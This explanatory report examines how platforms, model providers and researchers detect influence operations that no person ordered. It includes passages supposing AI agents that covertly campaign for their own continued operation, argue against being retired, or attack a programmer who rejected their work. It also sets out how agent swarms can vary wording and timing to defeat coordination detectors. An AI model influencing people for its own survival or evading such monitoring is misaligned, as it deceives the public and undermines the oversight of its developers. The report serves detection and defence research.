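# Detecting influence operations that have no human sponsor

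## What an influence operation is, and what it means for one to have no sponsor

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what people think or do while hiding who is behind it. Governments run them against foreign elections, consultancies run them for paying clients, and occasionally one person runs one alone. Common tools include invented news outlets, social media profiles of people who do not exist, and advertisements under false names. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has broken up hundreds of networks running such operations since it began publishing its findings, according to its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). The networks came from 81 countries, most often Russia (53 networks), Iran (41) and China (14).

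People who look for influence operations have mostly assumed a human adversary who wants an outcome, gives orders or pays, and then hides. AI agents put that assumption in doubt because they could end up influencing people when nobody asked them to. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it post, send messages, write code or buy things without anyone approving each step. Sponsorless influence is influence that no person ordered and that advances an AI system's aims or continued operation. A system has aims in this sense if its behaviour pushes steadily towards some outcome, whether or not it has an inner life.

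The sponsor of an operation is the person, firm or state that orders or pays for it and whose aims it serves (lawyers say "principal"). The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs an account or an AI agent, whether or not they intended what it did. The sponsor and operator are often different. Meta found that freelancers probably working for individuals in Russia were behind one network aimed at France and seven African countries. In another case, Meta traced 72 Facebook accounts and 16 Instagram accounts to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria and named no client, so the operator and sponsor may be the same person.

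An account is authentic if its holder is who or what they claim to be. An AI agent that openly identifies itself as one has an authentic account in this sense, even though many people would call it a bot. A profile that uses a real professor's name and photograph but is run by someone else is inauthentic.

Definitions differ on who must be behind an influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by actors who conceal their identity or intentions. The European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), the EU's diplomatic service, tracks "foreign information manipulation and interference", a pattern of intentional, coordinated manipulative behaviour by state or non-state actors. US law is narrower. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Malign Influence Center* section, "foreign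 malign influence" must come from a foreign government or from someone acting at its direction, on its behalf or with its substantial support. The section lists Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and lets the center's director add others.

An AI system acting for nobody falls outside the American definition. It fits the European one poorly, because someone would have to decide what "intentional" means for software. By contrast, Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) covers networks of accounts that work together and use false identities to mislead people, regardless of who gave the orders.

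### Detecting, removing and attributing

Headlines about a "Russian network taken down" combine three separate tasks. Detection is noticing that the activity exists and that its parts belong together. Removal requires a rule or law that the activity breaks. Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, about who is responsible. The British government plans to give all three tasks to a National Centre for Information Defence, which is to detect, attribute and disrupt information attacks by hostile states, according to Help Net Security's *Scammers clone candidates’ voices to steal cash and voter data* (2026).

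Investigators can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Help Net Security reported that in the autumn of 2026 X suspended more than 13,000 accounts it described as inauthentic. X connected them to three foreign influence operations, from Iran, Russia and China, but called the operations "suspected". EEAS analysts recorded 540 incidents in 2025 and attributed 29% of them to Russia and 6% to China, but did not name a culprit for the other 65%.

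The EEAS reports that the unattributed 65% of incidents show signs of coordination with channels it has already tied to Russia or China, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a pool of possible sponsorless cases. Those ties probably also help draw its analysts' attention to incidents. If so, an effort with no connection to either state had a poor chance of being counted.

Attribution can also succeed without giving a platform grounds for removal. Of the roughly 3,000 most active channels that the EEAS mapped, 2.5% were official state channels. These are openly run by states, so a platform that acts only against false identities has no reason to remove them.

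Four groups do this work, and each holds different data. One group, model providers, is fairly new to the work. These companies run an AI model on their own computers and keep records of the accounts that use it.

| Who | What they hold | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, such as Meta and X | Sign-up details, internet addresses, devices, advertising payments, timing of posts | Detect, remove accounts, sometimes attribute |
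| Model providers, such as OpenAI | Prompts and outputs, the language users write in, how they connect | Detect, ban users from the model, sometimes attribute |
| Intelligence agencies | Secret intelligence, along with reports from the rest of government | Attribute, warn officials |
| Outside researchers, journalists and public monitors such as the EEAS | Public posts, website registrations, web archives, interviews | Detect, attribute from open evidence, publish |

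Each group is limited in what it can see or do. A model provider can ban a user but cannot remove a post from someone else's platform, and it has no records when the operator uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Outside monitors can see only what platforms let them see. Of about 43,000 pieces of content that the EEAS logged in 2025, 88% were on X. The EEAS attributes this partly to fake accounts being easy to create there and partly to X's data being easier to get, since most large platforms restrict access.

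In the United States, the connection between intelligence agencies and the companies that hold account data has probably weakened. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which by law could draw on all the government's intelligence on the subject, lost many of its responsibilities to two other offices in a reorganisation in the summer of 2025, according to Defense One (2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had argued that coordination with social media companies raised constitutional concerns. The agencies are still looking for influence operations, and CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* describes intelligence assessments from the weeks before the November 2026 midterms that found Russian, Iranian and Chinese efforts under way.

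### The International Burke Institute

An ordinary case from August 2026 shows how the groups depend on each other. The International Burke Institute called itself an "expert community" in Israel. Its website carried research articles, a long list of scholars and a "sovereignty index" that scored countries on how independent they really were. The index made Russia look good and Western states look bad.

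OpenAI came across the institute while investigating AI-generated social media posts, many of which promoted it. The posts came from a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote their prompts in Russian, asked for comments mostly in English, and told the model to hide any linguistic trace that they were Russian. They connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia. One user also had ChatGPT make logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and kept asking for summaries in Russian of the channels' activity. Those summaries look like something an employee would prepare for a boss, though OpenAI did not draw that conclusion.

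None of this was visible from outside, but the website had many faults that anyone could check. OpenAI reviewed 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. A paper on migration by Kate Hooper and two colleagues appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist. An article on German politics called the government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the text had very likely been machine-translated.

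Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, checked archived copies of the institute's site, which was registered in February 2025 but stayed empty until that October. Its list of experts included scholars who had died before the institute existed, and a professor at George Washington University told the reporter that she had no association with it. Jessica Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, found at least three current and former experts from her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, on the list, none of whom had heard of the institute. The institute also named no founder or leader.

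Meta found its part of the operation only after OpenAI shared what it knew. It removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts, which together had a few hundred followers. Meta's evidence was of a different kind. It saw Instagram profiles of invented analysts and journalists, with AI-generated videos of the same invented faces talking to the camera, and about $6,400 of advertising, paid for mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. It also reported that the operators had planted papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites.

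OpenAI saw people at work, and Meta saw the false identities and the money. Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, cites the episode to argue that AI companies should report threats regularly, because they can see activity that platforms and governments may miss. The case supports her, although the operators happened to choose a model whose provider keeps records and reviews them.

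Detection and removal went smoothly, but attribution was less specific than the headlines implied. OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia", and Meta reported links to "actors in Russia". Neither named a firm or a state body, though Meta does so when it can. In the same report, it attributes other campaigns to the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations company, and to ANO Dialog, an organisation that the Moscow city government founded. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but said it could not tell how they were related to the operators in Russia.

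The institute denied the allegations. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it said that it works in Israel and publishes with "full source attribution", which is hard to reconcile with the case of the food scientist. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a better argument from the same dispute, that other people's use of the institute's work does not prove cooperation, funding or a common purpose. That is true, but it does not explain the borrowed names.

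The public record of this textbook case therefore identifies a country and a set of operators, but not who ordered the work. An unknown sponsor is very different from no sponsor, though the two can look alike from outside.

### Three degrees of human involvement

How far an operation is from having a sponsor depends on what people did, and the amount of AI it used is a poor guide to this. We can distinguish three degrees of distance.

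In the first degree, a person orders the influence and delegates the work to agents. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes something close to this. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which an American advertising firm runs and Israel pays for, published more than 100 AI-written articles in under a month. Meta removed a commercial network in Israel that had connected its fake accounts to an AI model so that they could write fitting comments automatically, probably for several clients. In both cases software did the work, but a client wanted the result. There would still be a sponsor if the software had more autonomy. Someone who tells an agent to make a candidate popular, and then does not look at it for a month, is still the sponsor of the resulting campaign, including any tactics they never thought of.

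In the second degree, a person runs an agent but did not order the influence. Suppose someone sets an agent to fix bugs in public software, and it starts a campaign against a maintainer who rejects its work. The best-known candidate is MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer in early 2026. Investigators may well find the operator, but "this person is behind it" would be wrong in the sense that matters for attribution, because the operator did not want the campaign.

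In the third degree, no person runs the system, or none could have known what it was doing. An agent might keep running on rented computers, with money it controls, after its operator has lost track of it. Or the influence might come only from the combined actions of thousands of agents, whose operators each see nothing odd in their own agent's behavior. Only influence of the first degree has a sponsor, though that sponsor may be well hidden.

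The main public threat reports of 2026 document no large case of the third degree. Meta published nine case studies alongside its account of Russia's largest campaign, and the investigators found links to people in each one. The EEAS connects even its unattributed incidents to Russian or Chinese networks.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who set out to find human adversaries will mostly find human ones. Meta says its section on AI and security covers hostile use of AI and leaves aside unintended behaviour by AI systems, though it mentions one such incident, in which a misconfigured test let an unreleased Meta model interact with a real website. Meta also says it has not yet seen hostile actors use agents extensively at scale, which suggests that even the first degree, in its fully automated form, was still uncommon in mid-2026. The reports probably lack third-degree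 cases partly because such cases are rare and partly because nobody was looking for them, but the reports don't show how much each reason contributes.

### The hard case

Influence is hardest to investigate when it has no sponsor, runs through authentic accounts, and involves only lawful acts, because each of these conditions rules out a different investigative method.

Attribution fails when an operation has no sponsor. Investigators can still follow logins and payments, but these lead to an operator who did not order the operation, or to nobody. If the accounts are authentic, platforms cannot remove them for false identity, and much detection fails too, because investigators often find operations by noticing invented people. If the acts are lawful, the police and courts cannot act and most sanctions do not apply. Investigators may also be unable to force a company to hand over its records,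 because that power usually depends on a suspected offence.

If an AI agent had built the institute in the Burke case without being asked, Meta could still have removed the invented analysts, but OpenAI might have had no Russian prompts or requests for summaries to read, because those came from people doing a job. If real analysts had instead praised Russia under their own names and disclosed the funding, the sponsor would have been visible and there would have been no false identity to act on. The case would need little change to be lawful. Copying the articles may have infringed copyright, but publishing a slanted index is legal in most democracies, and the EEAS describes the behaviour it tracks as "mostly non-illegal".

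Two of the three conditions are already familiar. State broadcasters have authentic accounts, and most foreign influence breaks no law. Investigators have little practice with operations that have no sponsor, and even less with operations that meet all three conditions.

An agent that says it is an AI and argues, within the law, for its own continued operation is hiding nothing, so it is doubtful whether "influence operation" is the right name for what it does. However, the common origin of many messages can still stay hidden. If a thousand real people each write to their representative because the same AI system suggested it, none of them has lied about who they are, but the representative has no way of knowing that one system prompted all the letters.

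## Removing accounts for using false identities

Meta takes down covert influence operations because their accounts use false identities, whether of people or organisations. A platform can establish that an identity is false without learning who ordered the deception, so the rule can work against an AI system acting on nobody's behalf much as it works against a government. The rule does not apply to account holders who are honest about who they are.

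### What Meta's rule requires

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the policy page in force in November 2026, defines inauthentic behaviour as complex deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, Pages or groups "controlled by the same individual or individuals". The aim must be to deceive Meta or its users, or to escape enforcement. The policy includes a stricter rule for coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), the sophisticated kind in which false identities are central and the operators take active steps to avoid detection or look authentic.

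A single fake profile does not count as coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), because the rule covers networks. The networks in Meta's August 2026 report ranged in size from 10 accounts and Pages aimed at Hungary to 1,263 run from Israel.

The accounts also have to work together, though coordination alone is not an offence. In *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, Rogers and Righetti (2025) looked for Facebook accounts that repeatedly shared the same links almost simultaneously. They found some influence operations, but mostly news groups, political activists, gambling advertisers and scammers. They concluded that Meta had narrowed its definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour so far that most of this activity could stay on the platform.

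Coordinated inauthentic behavior differs from the work of a busy newsroom because it uses false identities, which must mislead people about who is behind the accounts. The policy bans deception about "the identity, or origin of an audience or the entity that they represent". It applies whether or not the posts are true, so a network of invented nurses breaks the rule even if it posts only accurate statistics. A real nurse who posts nonsense under her own name does not break this rule, though she may break others.

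Meta can establish all of this without naming a sponsor, and its rules have come to rely less on sponsors over time. According to the page's change log, Meta once defined foreign or government interference as CIB "conducted on behalf of a foreign or government actor". It now defines foreign interference as CIB by operators in a different country from their audience, and it has dropped the separate category of government interference. It has also dropped a requirement that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, probably as part of a simplification it announced in December 2025. Investigators therefore no longer have to show a political aim, which would be hard to do for software.

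Read literally, the definition in Meta's current text does not cover a network of forty profiles of invented people opened by an AI agent that nobody controls, because no "individual" controls the network. The list of banned conduct further down the page is broader. It prohibits using inauthentic accounts to deceive people, without specifying who must be doing it. Meta also interprets its own rules and can delete a fake profile without a court's permission, so the gap would probably make little practical difference.

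The requirement of a "goal of deceiving" raises a similar question about whether software can have such a goal. Investigators already infer people's goals from their conduct, and a profile with an invented home town and a generated face is good evidence of deception whether a person or software made it.

### How X's rule compares

X's *Authenticity* (2025) reaches much the same result with a longer list of rules. It requires accounts to be genuine and transparent about their source, identity and popularity. It bans invented personas that people use to deceive others, including profiles with stolen or AI-generated photographs, but allows pseudonyms. One person may run up to ten accounts for different purposes, but those accounts may not post near-identical material or make each other look popular.

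Some of X's rules cover more than false identity. X bans buying and selling accounts, so an operation can break the rules before it posts anything. It also bans automation that violates its developer rules, and it holds users responsible for any outside software they connect to their accounts. An account holder is therefore responsible for what an agent does with the account, even if they never asked for it. This helps when an agent has an operator but no sponsor, because X can suspend the account without deciding whether the operator wanted the campaign.

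### Whether AI has made fake accounts harder to find

Meta's investigators identified generative AI use in every CIB network in the company's August 2026 report. The uses ranged from generated profile photographs to software that produced posts in several media with little human work on each one. In a campaign aimed at Armenia, the people in the AI-generated videos matched the profile photographs of the accounts that posted them, which would once have taken a lot of manual effort.

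Meta nevertheless judges that behavioural detection still works. This method looks at what accounts do, such as when they post and how they interact, and pays little attention to what the posts contain. Meta's view is sensible because a language model can give an invented student a convincing prose style, but someone or something still has to register the account, connect to the internet and decide when to post. In the Hungarian case, operators renamed a set of dormant Pages at the same time, just before the campaign began. In another network, different accounts posted identical stories in very quick succession. Better writing would not have hidden the renaming and would have hidden only part of the pattern in the other network.

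Meta's evidence for its judgement is weaker than its reasoning. The report describes networks that Meta caught through behavioural signals, technical indicators and links between accounts, so those networks were bound to have such signals. The report could read the same whether Meta caught 20 networks and missed 2, which would be excellent detection, or caught 20 and missed 200, which would be poor.

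To estimate how many networks it missed, Meta would need a list that someone else compiled independently. If OpenAI found ten networks on Facebook and Meta already knew about nine of them, Meta would probably be catching most networks on the platform, unless both companies tend to find the same easy cases. The August report includes a little of the data needed for this comparison. Only four of its nine case studies explain how Meta found the network. Three came from Meta's own investigations, and the fourth, the Burke Institute, came from an OpenAI tip. One tip is very weak evidence of how many networks Meta misses, especially since the institute's accounts had so few followers that Meta may have had little reason to look for them.

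Meta does not expect its advantage to last indefinitely. It calls AI agents a "qualitative shift" for which it must prepare its defences. Within weeks of the report, officials described campaigns in which that shift had apparently begun.

### The Iranian campaign

On 18 September 2026 The New York Times reported that Iran, China and two Israeli companies had used AI agents to run influence campaigns. According to News' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), the groups built their agents on freely available Chinese models. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with political posts and coordinated their messages. American officials and researchers considered the campaigns fairly crude, but among the first in which agents using Chinese models did nearly all the work. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, another summary of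 the investigation, goes further, reporting that agents handled "every stage".

Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts from the Iranian campaign, whose operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities. They ran meme accounts with about 79,400 followers and tagged journalists and politicians in their posts. Some of the content was AI-generated, but Meta does not mention AI agents. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of the operators' approaches to politicians and news outlets had succeeded, and that the campaign drew "meaningful but limited" engagement (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*).

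These two descriptions are of the same campaign. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* identifies the Iranian campaign in the newspaper's investigation as the one Axios had covered, and the follower counts match.

Both descriptions could be true. The "hundreds" of agents seem to be a total for several campaigns, and Meta counts only accounts on its own platforms. Meta also has a limited view of the operators' side of the connection. The operators connected only through proxy and hosting addresses in the United States and Canada, and they could run a downloaded model on their own machines without any AI company seeing it. An agent tagging a journalist may look much the same to Meta as an employee doing it. American intelligence agencies may have had better evidence, but the press summaries do not explain how officials knew that agents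 did the work.

Meta could remove the accounts whichever description is right, because the students and graphic designers were invented. The accounts' behaviour alone could not have shown whether a person ordered the campaign, but investigators had other evidence. Meta found links to actors in Iran, and US agencies, technology companies and security researchers traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed groups.

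### IntelEye's thousand accounts

IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 by veterans of the spyware maker NSO, seems to have left more of the decisions to its agents. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said it had bought about 10,000 social media accounts and that AI agents had run about 1,000 of them, Ynet reported. Sellek said the agents' model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, chose the topics and wording without direct human involvement. The accounts joined arguments about Israel's election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him.

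Sellek denied that this was an influence campaign and called it defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He conceded that the company should have told the platforms. According to The Jerusalem Post, he also said that the agents' comments had done little to increase engagement.

The firm has an obvious interest in presenting the work as research and distancing itself from what the accounts posted. If its description is accurate, it ordered the activity but did not choose the message. It would still be the sponsor, since it bought the accounts and set the agents to work, but an investigator would not find a candidate it wanted to win. Meta and X don't need to identify one before removing the accounts, because the accounts used false identities. If any of the 10,000 were on X, buying them was itself a violation of X's rules.

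The case also provides a total number of accounts, which Meta's threat report lacks. A Meta spokesperson told reporters that the company's automated systems had removed most of the accounts. This partly supports Meta's confidence in its detection, but published reports do not show how many of the 10,000 were on Facebook or Instagram, or how long they lasted. They also do not explain why agents never ran roughly 9,000 of them. Platforms may have blocked those accounts, or IntelEye may never have tried to use them.

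Meta's August report describes a commercial Israeli network that used an AI model to write comments automatically. The Times of Israel attributes that network to a firm other than IntelEye, which the newspaper does not name. Meta lists the network's targets as France, the United Kingdom, Australia, Iran, the United States and three African countries, while IntelEye's accounts were commenting on Israeli politics.

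### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an operation of the kind that Meta's report could not contain, one that the platform did not know about while it was running. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments. The Reddit forum had 3.8 million users, who post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive language models were in a real setting, not to study detection. Their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites warnings that malicious actors could use generative AI to manipulate public opinion.

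The accounts posted AI-written replies to people's opinions. A separate AI read those people's posting histories and guessed their age, race, gender, location and politics to make the replies more effective. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, some replies claimed to come from rape survivors, from someone who worked with trauma patients, or from Black people who opposed Black Lives Matter. Human researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), so the accounts were not autonomous.

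Forum users can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments, and that the personalised replies did best. Deltas record what people were willing to concede in the thread, so the figures do not show whether anyone still held the new view a month later.

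Reddit said it had not known about the experiment until after it ended, 404 Media reported. The forum's moderators found out because the researchers told them, as a planned step in the study, according to Ho (2025).

By then dozens of accounts had spent about four months arguing with strangers in a well-moderated forum. Human review may have made the comments harder to spot, and the experiment used older models on a different platform, so it is a poor guide to how much Meta missed in 2026. But a platform can evidently host an operation built on invented people without knowing it, and this one might never have been counted if the researchers had not disclosed it.

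All the accounts were eventually banned, and Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The objections concerned hidden automation, fabricated identities and profiling without consent, and did not depend on showing that the researchers were working for a political client.

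### Accounts that tell the truth about themselves

If an AI agent openly says it is an AI, a platform has no false identity to act on, and some platforms now allow labelled automated accounts. X's *Developer Agreement* requires automated accounts to carry a label. Reddit has put an "[App]" label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts since 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Social Media Today reported that Reddit may ask an unlabelled account that seems automated to confirm that a person is behind it.

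This check addresses automation more directly than a rule about false names, but it would not necessarily have stopped the Zurich team. People were behind those accounts, and Reddit does not plan to require users' real-world identities. A researcher could have confirmed that a human was present and then posted another AI-written comment. To do better, the check would have to detect one person verifying many accounts, or establish who wrote the comments.

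Platforms can still restrict a labelled agent for how it behaves. X bans bulk unsolicited replies and near-identical posts from several accounts, whoever is responsible. An agent arguing that its developer should not retire it can stay within these limits by posting at a moderate pace from one labelled account.

A true label can also leave out what readers would most want to know. "I am an AI agent" does not reveal who set the agent up, or that fifty other labelled agents with different names are following the same instructions. Meta's list of things that inauthentic accounts may not deceive people about used to include an asset's "ownership or control network", but Meta has since removed that item. To remove fifty correctly labelled agents, Meta would now have to argue that the accounts were inauthentic because together they gave a false impression of their origin.

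The rule applies even less to real people who post under their own names. X allows "authentically coordinating with others" to support or oppose a cause, and it lets social media managers run accounts for other people. Someone who lets an AI agent write all their posts still has an account in their own name, with their own photograph. For the same reason, the rule doesn't cover people who campaign openly to keep a particular AI model running.

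In September 2021, Facebook announced a policy against "coordinated social harm" by groups of real accounts that spread misinformation or hate together without breaking its rules on authenticity. It immediately used the policy against much of the online network of Querdenken, a German movement that opposed Covid restrictions, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021). A rule of this kind can reach authentic accounts, but the platform must then decide whether their activity is harmful. For lawful political argument, that is much harder and more contentious than deciding whether an account's stated owner exists.

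### Freelancers who did not know their client

Russian operations were already getting around this rule without autonomous AI, by using real people's accounts. In December 2025 Meta described two campaigns in sub-Saharan Africa run through local freelancers, who often used their own accounts. In most cases Meta had no evidence that the freelancers knew Russia was behind the work. Meta had documented Russia's use of local intermediaries in Africa as early as 2019, but by 2025 it saw the practice spreading and Russian networks relying less on purely fake accounts.

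The larger campaign involved 67 Facebook accounts, 70 Pages and 2 Groups. About 621,400 accounts followed at least one of the Pages. The campaign's operators spent around $107,300 on advertising. They were social media managers and search specialists, mainly in eight African countries, and some offered their services on freelance websites such as Upwork. They created Pages that claimed to be local news outlets and ran advertisements that praised Russia's position and attacked partnerships with France and the United States. They also bought advertising on the Facebook Pages of established media outlets.

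Meta inferred that the freelancers were centrally directed, although it did not see anyone giving them orders. It based this on the fact that people who otherwise worked independently ran the same or slightly altered advertisements, often within two days of each other. They also disguised words in the same way, writing "uk_ra_ine" and "fr@nce" to get past filters.

In the smaller campaign, a freelancer in Cameroon ran two supposedly independent news brands, Allô Afrique and Dernière Minute, probably for employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT. Some videos featured RT staff without mentioning where they worked. Meta thought this freelancer might have known who the client was.

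Meta removed both networks under its CIB rule, but it stresses what the freelancers did. They tried to avoid its checks on political advertising and used fake accounts to continue after its first removals. Meta would have had much weaker grounds for acting against a freelancer who declared the advertisements and accepted the first ban, although a Page posing as an independent local newsroom might still have broken the rule. Meta also observed that when it removed one social media manager, the campaign quickly found another. An AI agent with money could hire through the same websites, and the people it hired might know no more about their client than most of these freelancers apparently did.

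## Finding accounts that act too much alike

Meta inferred that someone was directing its freelancers in Africa because people who otherwise worked independently kept running nearly identical advertisements within days of each other. Coordination detection is a family of statistical methods that apply the same kind of reasoning, flagging accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. An investigator can use it without knowing whether the accounts are fake or who might have paid for them, so it looks well suited to detecting influence that has no sponsor.

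Many methods for finding accounts that act too much alike follow a procedure that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) described in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* and tested on Twitter data.

### From shared links to clusters

The investigator starts with a guess about what coordinated accounts might have in common, then records that behaviour for every account. This behaviour could be the web links they share, the posts they repost, the order of their hashtags or the half-hours in which they are active. In one of their five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that passed the same usernames among themselves. The steps are much the same for any behaviour, so web links can serve as the example.

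Each account becomes a list of numbers (a vector), with one number for every link that anyone in the data shared. That number is how many times the account shared the link, multiplied by a weight. Rarer links get higher weights because two strangers may easily post the same front-page story. The usual weighting, called TF-IDF, takes the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the link. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that half of them shared gets a weight of about 0.7, and a link that only ten shared gets about 6.9.

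The investigator then compares every pair of accounts using cosine similarity:

similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The top half multiplies the two accounts' numbers for each link and adds up the results, so links that only one of them shared contribute nothing. ‖A‖ is the length of A's vector, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths stops busy accounts from scoring high just because they post a lot. The score runs from 0, for accounts that shared none of the same links, to 1, for accounts that shared the same links in the same proportions.

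Suppose two accounts each shared ten links once, and every link has a weight of 1. If they have eight links in common, the numerator is 8 and each length is √10, so the score is 8/10, or 0.8. If they have only one in common, the score is 0.1. Now suppose the eight links in common are popular news stories with a weight of 0.7, and each account's other two links are obscure ones with a weight of 6.9. The score falls from 0.8 to about 0.04, even though the accounts still have most of their links in common, because popular links add little to it.

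Finally, the investigator connects every pair of accounts that scores above some threshold. Each group of connected accounts is a cluster. When Pacheco and colleagues compared the images that 2,945 accounts posted about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they found three clusters totaling 315 accounts. One cluster supported the protests and two opposed them, but the calculation did not show who ran any of them.

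### How similar is too similar?

The results depend heavily on the similarity threshold. Ideally, an investigator would measure how similar pairs of ordinary users are when they discuss the same subject in the same weeks, then set the threshold so that almost none of those pairs reach it. Researchers have often lacked such a comparison group, so they have kept a fixed percentage of the highest scores instead. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5% or 1% in several of their studies. This method flags some pairs even when nobody coordinated, because every dataset has a top 1%.

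Later work has not settled how similar accounts must be to count as coordinated. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), which covers the run-up to that year's US election, picked percentile cut-offs for X that produced very dense clusters, and left more quantitative ways of choosing them to future research. In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) surveyed 125 papers and concluded that the field still lacks well-defined null models, which are statistical descriptions of how alike accounts would look if nobody were coordinating.

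In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) tested how well the thresholds worked, using Twitter's archive of operations it had already caught. They used 49 million tweets to compare operation accounts from six countries with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics. They scored each method by its AUC, which is roughly the chance that it ranks a random operation account above a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. With thresholds from earlier research, the methods scored between 0.47 and 0.61, depending on which behaviour they compared. Even with thresholds tuned to the data, the best scored 0.72.

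Luceri and colleagues got a much higher AUC, 0.84, by merging five kinds of behaviour into one network and looking for accounts at its centre. A model trained on known operation accounts reached 0.95, but such training needs labelled examples, and nobody has an archive of influence operations without a sponsor. The test also covers only operations that Twitter caught, which may have been easier to detect.

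The choice of comparison group can overturn a finding. Wang and colleagues studied Twitter accounts tied to different governments and reported strategic interaction among thirteen states. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the claim with data on 26 campaigns and a control group of ordinary users who had posted on the same topics at the same time. At first, some states seemed close. Accounts from Qatar's operation interacted a good deal with those from the operations of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and Russia, China and Iran appeared to promote similar material.

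Pantè and colleagues gave each account a suspiciousness score for its replies and reposts. They took the share of the account's replies or reposts that went to another state's operation, and multiplied it by the number of those replies or reposts per post the operation had published. An account that sent half of its replies to a foreign operation, and replied once for every ten of the operation's posts, would score 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. They also measured five kinds of similarity, such as shared links and near-identical text. Then they checked whether the operation accounts of each pair of states scored higher than ordinary users matched to those states.

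None of the 197 tests found a significant difference. For Qatar paired with Egypt and the Emirates, the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time. The governments may still have cooperated, because the control data covered only some known operations, and officials could agree on a message in private without their accounts behaving alike. But the results show that people who argue about the same events can look coordinated when they aren't compared with ordinary users.

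### When agents vary what they post

Coordination detection assumes that independent people rarely behave very similarly. Operations used to be easy to detect this way because copying a post took much less work than writing a hundred different ones. Language models have removed most of the work of writing different posts.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI swarms will weaken this kind of detection. Filippo Menczer, one of the 22 authors, also helped devise the 2020 detection method. The paper defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared objective while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms. Such agents could write every post afresh in local slang and post at irregular hours, leaving less of the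 similarity that detectors look for. Attackers could also train them to imitate the statistical pattern of a real grassroots campaign. Schroeder and colleagues still want platforms to monitor for unusual coordination, mainly because monitoring would make operations more expensive to run.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also describes this risk, in which a campaign looks dispersed when each account is examined separately but is coordinated as a whole. The paper simulates such campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and measures what audiences saw and how their simulated beliefs changed. It does not show how many campaigns a detector would catch.

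*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) provides a better test. It mixes simulated campaigns into 1.07 million real messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. A language model wrote posts for 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, which never appeared on Telegram. Each invented channel had ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four that pushed a made-up story. The researchers therefore knew exactly which channels a detector should find, which is almost never the case on a real platform.

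| What the detector compared | AUC for an easy campaign | AUC for a harder one |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copied each other | 0.36–0.53 when each reworded the story |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 when all posted within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when they spread posts over six hours |
| Meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one a day, with vague stories |

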